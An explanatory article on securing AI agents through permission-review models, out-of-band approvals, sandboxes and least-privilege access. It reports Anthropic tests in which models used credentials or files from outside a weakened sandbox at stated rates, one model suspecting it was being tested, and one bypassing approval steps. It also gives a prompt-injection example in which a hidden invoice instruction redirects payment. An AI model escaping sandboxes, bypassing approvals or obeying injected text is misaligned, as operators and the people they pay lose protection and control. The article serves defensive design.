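Some coding agents use an automatic permission review, in which a second model examines each command and the conversation that led to it before the command runs. He and colleagues describe a user who asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The reviewer approves the test command because the user requested it. If the agent tried to send saved passwords to an outside server, the reviewer should block it as a high-risk action that nobody had requested. OpenAI has been encouraging Codex users to adopt this kind of review mode, according to The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*.

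The reviewer is also a model, and it uses the conversation to infer what the user wanted. If the conversation attributes an outsider's words to the user, both models may make the same mistake. For actions with serious consequences, the operator can require approval through a button or a separate sign-in that the software records outside the conversation. Writing "the user has approved this" in the conversation would then have no effect, however the text was labeled.

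A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. For example, the agent might be able to work on copies of files but have no internet connection, so an attempt to upload a document would fail even if text persuaded the agent to try.

Sandboxes can have gaps, however, and agents sometimes use them without any outside prompting. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside it:

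| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary work, because the test combined a weak sandbox with tasks that encouraged escape. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is large, but an operator should still build the sandbox as if the agent might try to leave it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could sometimes bypass approval steps.

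### Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Security engineers try to give each person or piece of software only the access that its task requires. The verified programmes apply this principle to their customers. Anthropic advises organisations to keep each tier in its own workspace or role and to grant access only to employees who need it. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the number of users allowed for a higher tier, all its workspaces lose access under the programme until it is back within the limit.

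Both companies also limit who can prompt a less restricted model. OpenAI does not allow customers to use Daybreak in products for the public. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to offer a service in which their own staff use the model and clients receive only the finished work. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, one approved company could put the model behind a public chat window and give thousands of unvetted people access to it.

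An operator can apply the same principle to an agent. Suppose a company uses one to process invoices that suppliers send by email. The agent needs to read the invoices and prepare payments, but not to send money or change a supplier's bank details. The company can give it read-only access to one mailbox and let it create drafts in the payment system. That system accepts drafts only for bank accounts already on its list, and an employee has to sign in separately to add an account.

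If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, the agent might follow it. An error in the harness might even label the text as coming from the user. The payment system would still reject the draft because the account is not on the list. But the agent could enter the wrong amount for a genuine supplier, so the company would also need a spending limit or an employee to compare large payments with the original orders.
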